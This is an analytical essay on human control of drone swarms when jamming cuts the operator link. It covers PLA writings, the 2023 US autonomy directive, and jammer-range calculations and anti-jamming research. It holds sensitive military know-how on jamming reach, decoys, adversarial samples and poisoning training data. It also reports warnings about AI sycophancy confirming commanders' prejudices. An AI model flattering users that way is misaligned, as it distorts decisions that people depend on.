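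An area limit works only if the drones can locate themselves accurately. A drone that accepts a false satellite position can attack a village outside its permitted zone while its records show it inside. The commander therefore also has to decide how uncertain a drone's position may be before it loses permission to fire. A time limit is more reliable, because an ordinary onboard clock keeps time well enough for a flight of an hour or two, provided the drone doesn't let satellite signals reset it.

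The rule for a failed link needs a definition of failure. If the limit is five seconds of silence, a steep turn that points an antenna the wrong way may cause the swarm to start acting on its own, but with a limit of ten minutes, the drones may wait through the whole attack. The link may also fail for only part of the swarm, since drones at one edge of the formation may still receive the operator's signal when the rest do not. It seems sensible for an abort order that reaches one drone to bind all of them, because a needless retreat usually does less harm than an unwanted attack. But the enemy could then send the whole swarm home by forging a single message, so the order needs strong authentication.

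Abort conditions have to replace the judgment of someone watching. A planner might program the swarm to stop if too few drones survive to finish the job, if their cameras give conflicting identifications of the target, or if people appear beside it. People are hard to detect with a cheap camera in smoke or at night. The planner also has to decide what the drones do after they abort. A reusable drone can fly home, but a one-way attack drone has to come down somewhere with its warhead, so the planner should also choose where.

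The authorization should also limit the number of attacks. Without a limit, a swarm sent to destroy a launcher can go on to attack everything that resembles it, because the drones that weren't needed for the launcher are still flying and searching for targets.

### A vehicle moving at 30 kilometres an hour

Suppose an officer sees a picture of a missile launcher on an open road with nobody near it and approves it as a target. The launcher drives off at 30 kilometres an hour, or half a kilometre a minute, and the swarm loses contact with both the officer and the target. After 5 minutes the launcher may be anywhere within 2.5 kilometres of where the officer last saw it, a circle of about 20 square kilometres. After 20 minutes the radius is 10 kilometres and the area is sixteen times as large, about 314 square kilometres, because area grows with the square of the radius.

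These are upper limits, because a heavy launcher mostly keeps to roads and a swarm with a good map could ignore the fields and lakes. Even so, the officer's approval goes out of date sooner than the word "authorized" suggests. A swarm that takes off 40 kilometres away and flies at 100 kilometres an hour needs 24 minutes to arrive. By then, an approval given at launch covers a circle of about 450 square kilometres, since the launcher could have moved anywhere within it. An update halfway would cut that to about 113 square kilometres. The time since the swarm's last contact therefore matters more than the time since launch.

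Searching faster solves only part of the problem. Twenty drones that each watch a strip 500 metres wide at 100 kilometres an hour can sweep about 17 square kilometres a minute. If they start 5 minutes after the last sighting, it takes them about 3 minutes to cover an area as large as the growing circle the launcher could have reached. If they start after 20 minutes, the circle is growing by 31 square kilometres a minute and they never catch up. They may still find the launcher by luck or by guessing its route, but the commander cannot be sure that they will.

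A larger area also contains more things that look like the target. If 100 trucks were spread evenly over the 314 square kilometres, about 6 would be in the smaller circle. If the swarm's software mistook one truck in 20 for the launcher, it would make on average 0.3 such mistakes in the smaller circle and 5 in the larger one, although there is only one launcher in either case.

After 20 minutes, the officer's approval still establishes that the launcher was a military target and important enough to justify the attack. It also covers the surroundings shown in the picture, but the launcher has since left them. The swarm has to decide whether the vehicle now in front of its cameras is the same one, whether it has parked beside a clinic, and whether its crew has abandoned it or surrendered. The officer never considered these questions, because they did not arise when the launcher was on the open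 road.

A tighter limit returns some of this judgment to the officer, but the swarm will then often find nothing it may attack. If the officer allows an attack only within 1 kilometre of the last sighting, the launcher can drive out of the permitted area in 2 minutes. A bridge will be in the same place after 20 minutes or 20 hours, although the traffic on it will change, so the officer can approve an attack on it and leave far less for the swarm to judge.

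### Orders that a machine can read

Some Chinese military writing calls for rewriting orders in machine-readable form. An officer might tell a human pilot to destroy the air-defence vehicles near the bridge before the crossing begins and to stay clear of the village. The pilot knows roughly what "near" means and will ask if the crossing seems to be late. A swarm that cannot ask needs the corners of a zone on a map, a start and end time, a list of vehicle types, a buffer in metres around the village, and a minimum confidence level for firing.

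Writing orders this way helps human control because it makes explicit the decisions that ordinary language leaves unstated. Somebody has to choose 300 metres or 800 for the buffer around the village, and the file can record who chose it. A spoken order to a pilot leaves much less to examine afterwards. Planners can also run the written order through a simulator before launch to see what the swarm would do if the village held more people than expected or the vehicles came from another direction.

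The confidence level is the number most likely to mislead a commander. Engineers will have calibrated the software's scores on pictures of particular vehicles in particular weather, without an enemy trying to deceive the camera. A commander who sets the level at 90 per cent therefore can't assume that nine out of ten attacks will hit the right kind of target. The share of attacks that go wrong also depends on how many similar objects are nearby, as the example of the trucks around the launcher shows, and the commander may not know that number.

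Intent is even harder to write down. When the human is outside the loop, as Li Jiafu describes that role, the machine acts on its understanding of what the commander wants. Suppose the commander wants to stop reinforcements from crossing a river, and the column turns back before the swarm arrives. A swarm working from a list of targets would attack the retreating column, while one acting on the commander's purpose might leave it alone, or might attack because it predicts that the column will try again tomorrow. A language model could translate an officer's prose into a machine-readable file and add a sensible rule for this case, but the officer would still have to notice that rule among the others and agree with it.

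### The American rule on lost communications

The United States is a useful comparison because it has published its rules for autonomous weapons. The current directive, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023 and cancelled the 2012 version. The distinction matters because commentators often cite the 2012 version's rule on lost communications.

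The U.S. Department of Defense's 2012 rule applied to semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, meaning weapons that attack only targets a human has selected. Designers had to ensure that, if communications degraded or failed, such a weapon would not choose and attack targets "that have not been previously selected by an authorized human operator". It could still attack targets already selected, so in the launcher example, the swarm could keep chasing that launcher but could not switch to another one it passed.

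The 2023 directive's policy section does not repeat that sentence, and it deals with lost contact less directly. Weapons must complete their attacks within time, area and other limits that match what commanders and operators intend. A weapon that cannot do so must end the attack or get more input from its operator, and if jamming has cut it off from the operator, it can only end the attack.

Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, notes that the limit on area is new, since the 2012 text limited only time. Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the original directive, concludes that the department cannot field autonomous weapons that are "unbounded in time and geography". He also points out that the new text softens the requirement for testing and training, which once had to "ensure" that weapons would behave as required and now have to "provide sufficient confidence"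 that they will.

The 2012 sentence restricts which target a disconnected weapon may attack, while the 2023 constraints restrict where and for how long it may attack. Permission to destroy any missile launcher in one valley for the next half hour could satisfy the 2023 constraints. But a swarm that found launchers there on its own would exceed what the 2012 sentence allowed a semi-autonomous weapon to do, so it would need approval as an autonomous weapon.

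Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the new directive kept the old definition of an autonomous weapon, which is one that can choose and attack targets by itself once activated. Because the definition depends on what a weapon can do, it includes a swarm that normally waits for orders but finds its own targets when jamming cuts it off. The directive also explicitly covers weapons that have both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. Apart from some defensive and non-lethal uses, such weapons need the approval of two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development, and senior approval again before fielding. A substantial change in the countermeasures that planners expect from an enemy can trigger a new review, so a swarm approved for use against one type of jamming might need another review if the enemy adopts a different type.

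The 2023 version relies more on radio in one area. The 2012 version exempted supervised defensive weapons from senior review only where people were on the spot, and Scharre says those people could shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. The 2023 version also exempts such weapons when they defend a base or ship from somewhere else over a network, so the supervisor's ability to stop one may depend on a connection that an enemy can attack.

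Officials can waive some of these rules. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic asked the department to limit its use of waivers and to make its reviews transparent. They also want national law and an international treaty, which a later administration could not rewrite as easily as a directive. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, thinks the directive's definitions need an update and complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The directive still binds the department's staff to a procedure. A signed article in *PLA Daily* or *People's Navy* binds nobody, so comparing it with the directive as if they were rival policies would be unfair to both countries.

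### Whether approval before launch counts as control

Armies have long used weapons they cannot recall, such as artillery shells. Most people would still say that the officer who orders a shot controls it, because the shell lands within a minute or so, roughly where the crew aimed it, and the officer can be fairly sure what will be there. On this view, an officer has similar control over a swarm launched with a fixed target, a small area and a short time limit, even though the swarm is slower and more elaborate than a shell.

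Decisions made before launch can also be better than decisions made in flight. A planning staff may have hours, good maps, a lawyer and colleagues who disagree. An operator with a flickering picture and 96 drones has seconds, and may simply approve what the machine suggests. Preset limits on area and time don't depend on a radio link, so jamming alone cannot cancel them. A commander who lets the swarm navigate and divide up tasks has not necessarily let it choose targets. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, warn against treating a whole system as autonomous because some of its functions are.

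An officer who approves a type of target approves only a description, and the swarm decides which objects fit it. The wider the description, the less the officer knows about what will happen. Permission to attack any military vehicle in a province for 24 hours specifies a target type, an area and a time limit, but the officer who gives it still knows almost nothing about who will die. Requiring such limits therefore does not guarantee control unless someone also checks how tight they are.

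A commander who approves an attack in advance also cannot call it off once the swarm is out of contact. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, to which China is a party, requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. The swarm in the example was out of contact for 20 minutes, during which a human with a link might have learned a good deal about the target. Unless the swarm itself can recognise that the target is not a military one, the attack will not be cancelled. Defenders of prior authorization can reply that an artillery crew cannot stop a shell in the air either, but a shell is in the air for only a minute.

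Zhu Qichao and Long Kun (2019), at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, reviewed Scharre's book on autonomous weapons in 自主武器如何变革未来战争 (how autonomous weapons change future war). They say the book's central question is whether to give up life-and-death decisions on the battlefield to machines (生死攸关的决策权是否应该让渡给机器). An advocate of prior authorization would say that the commander has not given up the decision, only taken it early. That is a fair description of an attack on a bridge, but not of an attack on a vehicle that the swarm found 20 minutes after the commander last heard from it.

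States at the United Nations disagree about both the form and the necessary degree of human control over lethal autonomous weapons, according to 致命性自主武器全球治理中"人类控制"的联盟政治 (Zhu Rongsheng, Qiao-Franco and Su, 2023), a paper on the coalition politics of the issue. In a 2022 UN working paper, China accepts highly autonomous weapons only if they stay under human control and humans can suspend them at any time. A swarm out of its operator's reach would not seem to meet that condition.

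Permission that expires would give commanders some protection without a continuous link. Each time the swarm made contact, the operator could renew its authority to attack for, say, 5 minutes, after which it would lapse unless renewed. The messages would be tiny, so they would suit the small windows of spectrum that Li Jiafu expects. If each renewal came with a fresh sighting, the launcher could never be more than 2.5 kilometres from its last known position. The enemy could still stop the swarm from attacking by jamming it for longer than 5 minutes. A commander could extend the period to 20 minutes to prevent this, but the launcher could then be anywhere in a larger circle, with more trucks inside it.

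## Chinese doubts about letting swarms act alone

A commander who approves an attack before launch relies on the swarm to apply that approval correctly, and Chinese military authors have published many doubts about whether it would. Few of them oppose swarms altogether. Ditter cites researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences who wrote in 2024 that unmanned platforms were not ready to replace most soldiers, which leaves open whether they will be one day.

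### Too many machines to command

Some Chinese authors warn that commanding many unmanned systems at once may cause chaos. The number of possible conflicts grows much faster than the number of drones. Ten drones form 45 pairs that might collide or choose the same target, while 96 drones form 4,560.

Supporters of swarms reply that the drones can solve this problem by coordinating with each other. Huanqiu says the control algorithm of Atlas, a 96-drone system that one technician operates, gives each drone a "smart brain" (智慧大脑) that lets it share information with the others and adjust its position relative to them. The system also launches one drone every three seconds so that each has a safe space to fly.

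This is a decent answer for a single swarm from one maker, but it helps little when several swarms, crewed aircraft and artillery share the same airspace under different commanders. Losing the operator link makes this worse, because nobody can tell the swarm that the plan has changed or that friendly troops have entered its area. A commander can reserve an area for the swarm until its permission to attack runs out, but must then keep everyone else away, even if an opportunity appears there.

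### One bad drone in the network

Another objection is that interference with one drone may bring down the whole network. If jamming only silences the drone, its neighbours lose whatever it was relaying and can try another route. A drone that keeps transmitting false information is harder to deal with. Suppose 100 drones agree on a target's position by repeatedly averaging their own estimates with those of their neighbours. If one drone has accepted a false satellite position and never revises its estimate, the other 99 estimates will gradually move towards it and, if the averaging continues long enough, all match it.

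The network without a centre that Luo and colleagues propose for coping with losses doesn't solve this problem, because the network in the example has no centre either. Engineers can program each drone to discard the most extreme reports before averaging, which works if enough of its neighbours send correct reports.

*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a survey from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that some Chinese authors propose using a blockchain, a shared record that no single member can secretly alter. They argue that it would protect a system even if an enemy compromised one member. The blockchain would show that nobody had changed a drone's report after the drone sent it, but not that the report was true. Maintaining the record also takes extra messages, and a jammed swarm has little capacity to send them.

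Other authors in the survey prefer networks that form temporary links and reorganise themselves when drones drop out. Some also note that a swarm needs a more complex network than a remotely controlled drone does, because its members must constantly share data. That need is hard to reconcile with Li Jiafu's small window of spectrum, especially when drones have to agree on what they are looking at.

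### Wu Minwen on deciphered algorithms

Senior Colonel Wu Minwen of the National University of Defense Technology warned that an enemy may decipher a swarm's algorithms. Wu's article appeared on China Military Online, a PLA news site, on 21 December 2020, as Ditter reports. As a hypothetical example, an enemy that knows a swarm always sends its nearest free drones to a new target can use a few cheap decoys on one flank to draw them away. If it knows that the swarm abandons its mission after losing half its drones, it can stop shooting then and save ammunition.

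Wu's warning applies most to self-directed swarms, the kind that the argument from jamming recommends. A person makes the decisions for a remotely piloted drone, so capturing one reveals little about how that person thinks. In a self-directed swarm, the drones carry the decision rules on board, usually with a copy in each, so a single captured drone could reveal them. If each of 96 drones had a 2 per cent chance of landing intact in enemy territory, the enemy would have about an 86 per cent chance of getting at least one.

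Wu's remedy is encryption. Encrypting the messages between drones hides their contents, and encrypting the stored software makes a captured drone harder to read. But a drone has to decrypt its software to run it, so it must carry the key or receive it by radio. Designers could load the key just before take-off into memory that loses its contents when the power fails. That would protect the software in most crashes, though probably not in a drone that the enemy lured down with its battery still working. Encryption also meets only part of a swarm's security needs. Dai and colleagues treat the security of communications as one of five problems, along with the security of each drone, the network, the members' identities and the data.

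Encryption can't hide how the drones move. Liu, He and colleagues, the PLA-linked team that modelled how jamming disrupts swarming, were trying to recognise swarm behaviour as well as suppress it. An enemy with radar recordings of several attacks might work out the swarm's important rules without taking a drone apart. Designers can add some randomness to make the swarm less predictable, but this also makes it less predictable to its own commander, which is a serious drawback if the commander must approve everything before launch.

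An enemy could also interfere before launch. Several authors in Bresnick's survey worry that adversaries could contaminate training data or tamper with algorithms, and that it is impossible to be sure nobody has already broken into a network. An operator monitoring a drone might notice it behaving strangely, but can't monitor it once the link is lost.

### Distrust of machine judgement

The doubts that matter most for an attack are about whether the swarm can correctly identify what its sensors detect. Bresnick read 130 Chinese-language journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles to it. People affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of the 59, defence industry staff 16, and academics at civilian universities 12. Most of the remaining 11 gave no affiliation.

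These authors describe existing AI as "weak", meaning suited to specific tasks with clear requirements and limits. They doubt that it can make value judgments or tell combatants from non-combatants. Many complain that nobody can explain how a neural network reached its answer, and some fear losing control of it. They also mention adversarial samples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. On a battlefield, one might be a painted pattern that makes a model mistake a bus for a missile launcher.

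The claim that AI cannot reason beyond mathematical calculation predates current language models, which reason in words quite well. But a small drone that has lost its link can't reach a model in a data centre, so the swarm may not benefit much from that progress.

The complaints about data have held up better. China has not fought a war for more than four decades, so it has little combat data for training models. Its exercises are less intense than real fighting, and a model trained on them may behave differently in battle. Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy add that some military data exists only on paper. Even data from a real battle can be hard to label because the enemy tries to deceive the sensors. An analyst may not know, for example, whether a burnt-out vehicle was a launcher or a decoy.

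In response, Chinese authors propose generating data by simulation, using methods that learn from few examples, adding human knowledge directly and hiring commercial firms. Simulation can produce any number of images of a launcher in any weather, but it will include an enemy's tricks only if the programmers think of them first. Human knowledge may help more with these tricks, since a soldier can explain how decoys usually differ from real targets.

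Chinese writers disagree about what to do when jamming breaks the link. Some want more autonomy, so that the drones depend less on communication. Others want better communication, through 5G networks or radios that detect and avoid interference. Better communication keeps a person available to check the target, which is a good reason to prefer it for anyone who distrusts the software's judgement. But it requires a network that can withstand an enemy determined to break it. Most of these writers favour developing the weapons anyway, because they think AI gives China its best chance of overtaking the American military.

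Bresnick chose the survey's 59 articles because they discussed obstacles, so they cannot show how common doubt is. Six of the seven pairs of search terms listed in the report concern deterrence, nuclear weapons or strategic stability, and none concerns drones, which probably gives fears about escalation more weight than a search for swarm papers would have. Bresnick also treats recommendations as signs of weakness, reasoning that open criticism of the PLA can damage a career. This is reasonable, but an engineer who recommends better sensors may simply want funding for them. Censorship could bias the sample in the other direction by removing the harshest criticism.

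### Untrained units and missing rules

Chinese authors also object that units lack the training to use swarms and that the PLA lacks regulations for them. More autonomy solves neither problem. Officers who must write a swarm's orders in machine-readable form need to learn how it interprets them, which they can do only by flying it often and seeing it go wrong.

Regulations would also have to specify who is responsible for a mistake. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found Chinese writers worrying that responsibility is hard to assign because so many people take part in making and using an autonomous weapon. If a disconnected swarm hits a clinic, the fault may lie with the officer who drew the permitted area, the engineer who trained the recognition software or the staff who supplied an old map. An officer who doesn't know who the PLA will blame has a strong incentive to keep the swarm on the ground,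 or to write its permission so vaguely that someone else seems responsible.

Writers in Bresnick's survey also complain that developers build combat systems in "scattered and chaotic conditions", without the technical standards and shared designs that would let one system work with another. They add that the PLA cannot fully evaluate an autonomous weapon, because it cannot test every situation the weapon might meet. For example, ten conditions, such as weather, terrain and strength of jamming, with three settings each, give 59,049 combinations. Testing each one once would take about 16 years at ten flights a day.

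The usual reply is to write standards, build dedicated test sites and simulate most of the combinations. Several authors want engineers to test each part alone and then within the larger system. For a swarm, this means testing the single drone first and then the group, because a hundred drones that each work properly may still confuse one another.

Units have started to get some practice. The China Aerospace Studies Institute's *9th Aviation Brigade Likely Validates Manned-Unmanned Teaming Combat Methods* reports that Chinese air force combat units were helping to test methods for flying crewed aircraft with drones as early as 2024. A maintainer in the Wuhu-based brigade claims that his unit supported work on methods for the J-20 stealth fighter to penetrate enemy defences with drones. This weakens the complaint about untrained units, at least for the air force. But a pilot flying near the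 drones is much more likely to stay in contact with them than an operator far behind the front, so units may learn little from the trials about how a swarm would act on its own.

### "Humans plan and AI executes"

On New Year's Eve 2024, *PLA Daily* published an article arguing that AI must not replace human decision-makers. The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025) summarises its reasoning. A human commander can respond to a changing situation and exploit an enemy's weakness, while AI stays within the preset limits of its algorithms and rarely does anything original. *PLA Daily* preferred a model in which "humans plan and AI executes" and, according to DT Next, called for AI to work "in tandem" with human decision-makers.

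An advocate of self-directed swarms could accept that formula, because people would still plan the attack and the swarm would execute their plan after the link failed. This would violate the formula only if planning had to continue during the mission, or if a human also had to oversee the execution. The Star's summary mentions an element of human oversight, but that could mean watching the attack or checking the orders beforehand.

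The same ambiguity affects attempts to count opinions. An analyst writing in War on the Rocks searched the full text of Chinese military articles for terms about AI, command and Party control. The analyst counted an article as supporting the commander's authority if it explicitly gave a human commander the final decision or responsibility for it, in phrases such as "the commander decides". Zhao and Su, who want drones to strike on authority given beforehand, could write that phrase sincerely. This method can measure how often writers affirm human authority, but it doesn't distinguish writers who want the decision made before launch from those who want it made just before the strike.

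A 2026 *PLA Daily* article raised a newer worry, sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to tell users what they want to hear. According to the South China Morning Post, the article warned that this could reinforce commanders' prejudices, distort assessments and confirm choices they had already made. The warning concerned generative AI in command, intelligence and wargaming rather than drones, but it matters for swarms because a staff might use such a system to prepare a swarm's orders. If a commander wrongly believes that a village is empty and the software's output supports that belief, the error goes into the swarm's instructions, and nobody can correct it after the link fails.

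*PLA Daily* has also published the case for moving faster. Another 2026 article, which the South China Morning Post also covered, drew on the war in Iran to argue that AI had proved its value in tasks from intelligence analysis to target identification. It described the rapid adoption of AI for combat as "inevitable" and necessary for the PLA to gain an advantage. The article concentrated on battlefield awareness, so it conflicts less with the other writers' caution than the headlines suggest, because someone can want software to find targets quickly and still want a person to decide whether to attack them.

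### Party control and central command

Some of the resistance to delegation is ideological. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found that many of the writers they studied seemed to follow Marxist and Maoist teaching that people, rather than weapons, decide wars. These writers argued that humans still design and produce every machine, that war is about influencing a human enemy, and that machines lack human ingenuity and flexibility. Only the point about flexibility gives a commander much reason to stay in contact with a swarm in flight; the point about design, for example, holds even if no one can reach the swarm.

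The claim that the PLA's command culture will hold back autonomy comes mainly from outside analysts. In *China bets big on military AI*, Bresnick suggests that centralised decision-making may limit the PLA's use of AI decision-support systems, and doubts whether the PLA has enough skilled staff. These systems advise commanders, so applying the point to swarms requires a further inference that leaders reluctant to take advice from a machine would also be reluctant to let one act. Pollpeter and Kerrigan instead base their inference on the PLA's long-standing claim that political indoctrination and human will give it advantages over its opponents. Both would count for less if machines did the fighting.

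Central control might instead make self-directed swarms more attractive. The Party keeps committees in PLA units, where commanders and political officers take major decisions together. A committee has time to discuss a swarm's orders before launch, but hardly any to discuss a target that will be gone in two minutes. The swarm will then follow its orders without political doubts or ambitions of its own, which might appeal to leaders who distrust their officers. The PLA has openly criticised its officers for the "five incapables", a list of failings that includes being unable to judge a situation or deal with the unexpected. However, Pollpeter and Kerrigan found no article proposing to use AI to make up for these failings.

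A centralised army also expects subordinates to report surprises and wait for instructions, which a disconnected swarm can't do. So the effect of Party control probably depends on whether leaders care more about writing the orders themselves or being able to change them. Neither the Chinese articles nor the outside analysis settles this, so it is too early to conclude that Party control holds back the use of swarms.

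### Autonomy for finding targets

The most direct evidence of restraint comes from Chen and Stewart's April 2025 survey, which found that its Chinese sources stressed autonomy only for non-lethal tasks, such as reconnaissance and targeting. Targeting here means finding, identifying and tracking something to attack, and it is non-lethal only because a person still decides whether to fire. If the PLA built swarms on that basis, a swarm that lost contact with its operator could still find and track a launcher but could not attack it.

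Chen and Stewart's finding is best read as a description of what their sources mostly discussed. Authors who do not stress autonomous attack have not necessarily rejected it, and some elsewhere in the literature have openly accepted it, including Yuan Yun and colleagues in 2019 and Zhao and Su in 2024.

They also had access only to open sources, and reconnaissance is a safer subject for a journal article than lethal autonomy. Published articles could emphasize non-lethal tasks even if the military privately had quite different plans.

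*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 concerning AI for command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence, surveillance, reconnaissance and targeting. The requests show that, despite the doubts in its journals, the PLA is trying to buy help with the tasks that Chen and Stewart's sources stressed. But because the researchers selected those categories themselves, their study can't show whether the PLA was also asking for weapons that attack on their own.

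Chen and Stewart finished their survey before the newest papers appeared. One of these, from May 2026, is the Northwestern Polytechnical University simulation that DroneXL covered, in which a jammed swarm goes on to destroy its targets.

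## Calculations and simulations of swarms under jamming

The argument from jamming depends on the claim that a jammer will break the operator link but leave the drones able to communicate with each other. A short calculation can check this physical claim, which is usually true of a tight formation but can be false for a swarm that has spread out to search. It is harder to determine whether software can do the operator's work once the link is lost, and Chinese engineers have studied that question mostly in simulation.

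### How far a jammer reaches

A receiver loses a message when the jamming that reaches it is too strong compared with the signal it needs. In free space, where nothing blocks or reflects the signals, and with equal antennas and bandwidth, the comparison is simple:

*jamming-to-signal ratio = (jammer power ÷ sender power) × (sender distance ÷ jammer distance)²*

Both distances are measured to the receiver. They are squared because a signal spreads over a sphere, whose area grows with the square of its radius.

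Suppose a drone is 5 km from a 100-watt jammer and 20 km from an operator who transmits at 10 watts. The jammer is ten times as powerful and four times as close, so the jamming arrives 160 times as strong as the operator's commands. A second drone 200 metres away transmits at only 0.1 watts, a thousandth of the jammer's power, but it is 25 times closer, so the jamming is only 1.6 times as strong as its signal. In decibels (dB), where every 10 dB is a factor of ten, the jamming is 22 dB stronger than the operator's signal and 2 dB stronger than the second drone's.

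Radios can tolerate jamming stronger than the signal if they spread each message over much more bandwidth than it needs. If the receivers here tolerate jamming about 32 times as strong as the signal (15 dB), the operator link fails within about 11 km of the jammer, but the drone-to-drone link fails only within about 1.1 km.

In practice the swarm moves away from its operator as it approaches the jammer. If the jammer is beside the target, 25 km from the operator, a swarm flying straight there at 100 km/h loses its link to the operator 9 km from the target. For nearly five minutes after that, the drones can still coordinate with each other but cannot receive orders. They lose contact with each other only in the last 40 seconds of the flight.

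This supports two of the PLA authors' premises, that a swarm can outlast its operator link, as Li Jiafu's claim about small windows of spectrum requires, and that the link tends to fail on the final approach. But by the same numbers, the operator stays in contact until 5.4 minutes before the attack. A missile launcher driving at 30 km/h can cover 2.7 km in that time, compared with 7.5 km since the swarm took off. If a commander confirms the target at last contact, the swarm therefore has to search about an eighth of the area it would have to search if the target were last confirmed at takeoff. The example makes a good case for letting a swarm finish an attack that someone has just approved, but a weaker one for letting it choose targets.

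The operator may also keep receiving video after the drones stop receiving commands. When the drone is 5 km from the jammer, the operator's receiver is 25 km from the jammer. If the drone sends video at 10 watts, the jamming at the operator's receiver is 6.4 times as strong as the video signal, or 8 dB, which is within the tolerance. At 1 watt, the ratio would be 18 dB and the video link would fail. These figures assume the same tolerance for video and commands, which is generous because video usually has less protection than short commands.

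Small changes to the assumptions greatly alter these distances. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the operator 20 km from the drone unless stated otherwise.

| Change to the example | Operator link fails within | Drone-to-drone link fails within |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 km | 1.1 km |
| The drones are 1 km apart | 11 km | 5.6 km |
| A relay aircraft 5 km away repeats the commands at 10 watts | 2.8 km | 1.1 km |
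| The jammer aims a beam that makes it ten times as strong | 36 km | 3.6 km |
| The jammer has to cover ten times the bandwidth | 3.6 km | 360 m |
| The drones' antennas suppress the jamming by 20 dB | 1.1 km | 110 m |
| Four such jammers transmit from the same place | 22 km | 2.2 km |

The row on spacing is the most awkward for advocates of self-directed swarms, because drones looking for scattered targets have to spread out. At five times the spacing, a jammer can cut their links from five times as far away. Directional antennas help both the swarm and the jammer, but a jammer's beam covers only part of the sky and a swarm can approach from several directions.

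Breaking the links inside a tight swarm takes many jammers or a powerful one. A 100-watt jammer cuts the drones' link to their operator over about 400 square kilometres, but it cuts the links between drones 200 metres apart over only 4 square kilometres. A defender would therefore need at least a hundred of these jammers to cut both kinds of link over the larger area. Alternatively, one jammer of about 2 kilowatts could break the 200-metre links from 5 km away. Protecting one headquarters takes far less jamming than covering a province.

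A hill can shield a drone from a jammer, but it can also cut the drone's link to its operator, even without jamming. Flying low therefore protects a swarm from jammers but often blocks its operator's signal too. Terrain is more likely to block the operator's signal than the jammer's because the operator's link is longer and starts near the ground.

Planners can account for some of this when choosing a route. In *Optimization of multi-UAV cooperative search paths under communication constraints*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) estimated how much signal the drones would lose through obstacles and included that loss in each path's score. In simulation, their improved search algorithm raised the mission success rate by 23 per cent over the standard version. This result compares two algorithms, so it doesn't show how much the terrain itself affected success.

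### Keeping the link alive

The review by Zhao, Tong and colleagues matches countermeasures to kinds of interference. Against noise jamming it recommends spread-spectrum signals and frequency hopping, in which sender and receiver jump between channels in an agreed pattern. A jammer without the pattern has to spread its power over every channel, as in the table's row on bandwidth. Against false commands the review recommends encryption and authentication. For faults in sensing and flight control, such as false targets planted in a drone's data, it suggests models that flag anomalies.

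A drone's options against jamming depend heavily on its size. For the smallest aircraft, Zhao, Tong and colleagues list only frequency hopping and switching to another link. Larger multi-rotor drones can also use directional beams and relays, fixed-wing aircraft can manoeuvre away from the interference, and large long-endurance drones can fall back on redundant links. This is a problem for anyone who wants swarms because they are cheap, since the cheapest drones have the fewest ways to stay in contact. The review is mainly about civil work, though, such as deliveries and mapping after disasters. Its summary describes swarms as running in "autonomous or semi-autonomous" mode, so even a civil swarm may fly without continuous direction.

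Researchers at the PLA's Army Engineering University have worked on protecting the ground-to-drone link that the argument from jamming treats as lost. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial-Domain Anti-Jamming for Unmanned Systems with Lacking Prior Information*, simulated a ground transmitter sending to a drone that carries a row of ten antennas. By changing how it combines the antennas' outputs, a receiver can cancel most of the signal from one direction and keep the signal from another. Most existing methods need to know in advance where the wanted signal will come from, which is difficult on a moving drone.

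Pan and colleagues' receiver identifies the ground station's signal automatically. It estimates the direction of every incoming signal, isolates each one in turn and compares its spectrum with the expected type of transmission. A close match is either the ground station's signal or its reflection from a building, which arrives later. The receiver can discard the reflection or align it with the original and add the two. Adding them improved the result by about 2 dB.

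With two noise jammers and no reflections, the recovered signal was almost as clean as the theoretical best, with an error of −11.25 dB against −11.65 dB. A competing method could not recover the message. Stronger jamming barely affected the new method, although the team set the jamming at only 5 dB in its main comparison, far below the 22 dB in the example above. Performance fell when the wanted signal was faint, because the receiver missed some signals and misclassified others. Imperfect antennas also reduced performance, and the method needs a lot of computing. A jammer that imitated the ground station's signal might well pass the spectrum test, and Pan and colleagues leave intelligent jamming to later work.

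The simulated link carried 2,000 bits a second, which is ample for an order to abort but far too little for video. Size is another constraint. An array of ten antennas half a wavelength apart would be about 56 centimetres long at 2.4 GHz, a common drone frequency, or 23 centimetres at 5.8 GHz. That would fit along a wing more easily than on a small quadcopter. But if the array suppressed the jamming by 20 dB, the operator in the earlier example could send commands until the last 50 seconds of the flight, which would remove most of the reason for letting the swarm act alone.

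A different approach is to send less as the link gets worse. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Information Elastic Adaptation Method for Unmanned Systems Based on Communication Quality Assessment*, describe a system from the 54th Research Institute of CETC, the state electronics company behind the Atlas swarm. The system measures signal strength, errors and noise, predicts the link's quality at the next moment, and chooses one of five levels of content to send. It sends raw video over the best link, increasingly compressed video at the next two levels, still images that contain a target at the fourth, and text over the worst.

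The software judged the link's current quality correctly 99 per cent of the time and predicted its quality at the next moment correctly 85 per cent of the time. Because some predictions are wrong, the system makes each one in two ways and switches only when they agree. In a flight test, raw video used 4.59 megabits a second, target images 0.81 and text about 0.03. Chen and colleagues say the system keeps transmission stable under strong electromagnetic attack, but they describe no jammer in either test, so they have shown only that it adapts to changes in link quality.

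The fourth level would be enough to send the single picture that a commander could use to approve an attack. A picture of about 100 kilobytes would take one second to send at that rate, and only about 25 seconds even at the speed the text used.

### Working with weak or broken links

Other Chinese engineers assume that communication will be poor and try to design swarms that can work despite it. In their review of loitering munitions, Zou and colleagues examine how well current artificial intelligence suits these weapons, and they say that present methods still face serious challenges in sensing, planning, guidance and networking. Their doubts deserve some weight because the review comes partly from a weapons research institute, though review articles tend to end with problems that call for more funded research.

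*Software-defined resilient networking architecture for UAV swarms* (Gan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to move "control authority" when an enemy destroys or jams parts of a swarm. The term here refers to authority over the network, such as which controller decides how to reconnect the surviving drones, and not to a handover from a person to a machine.

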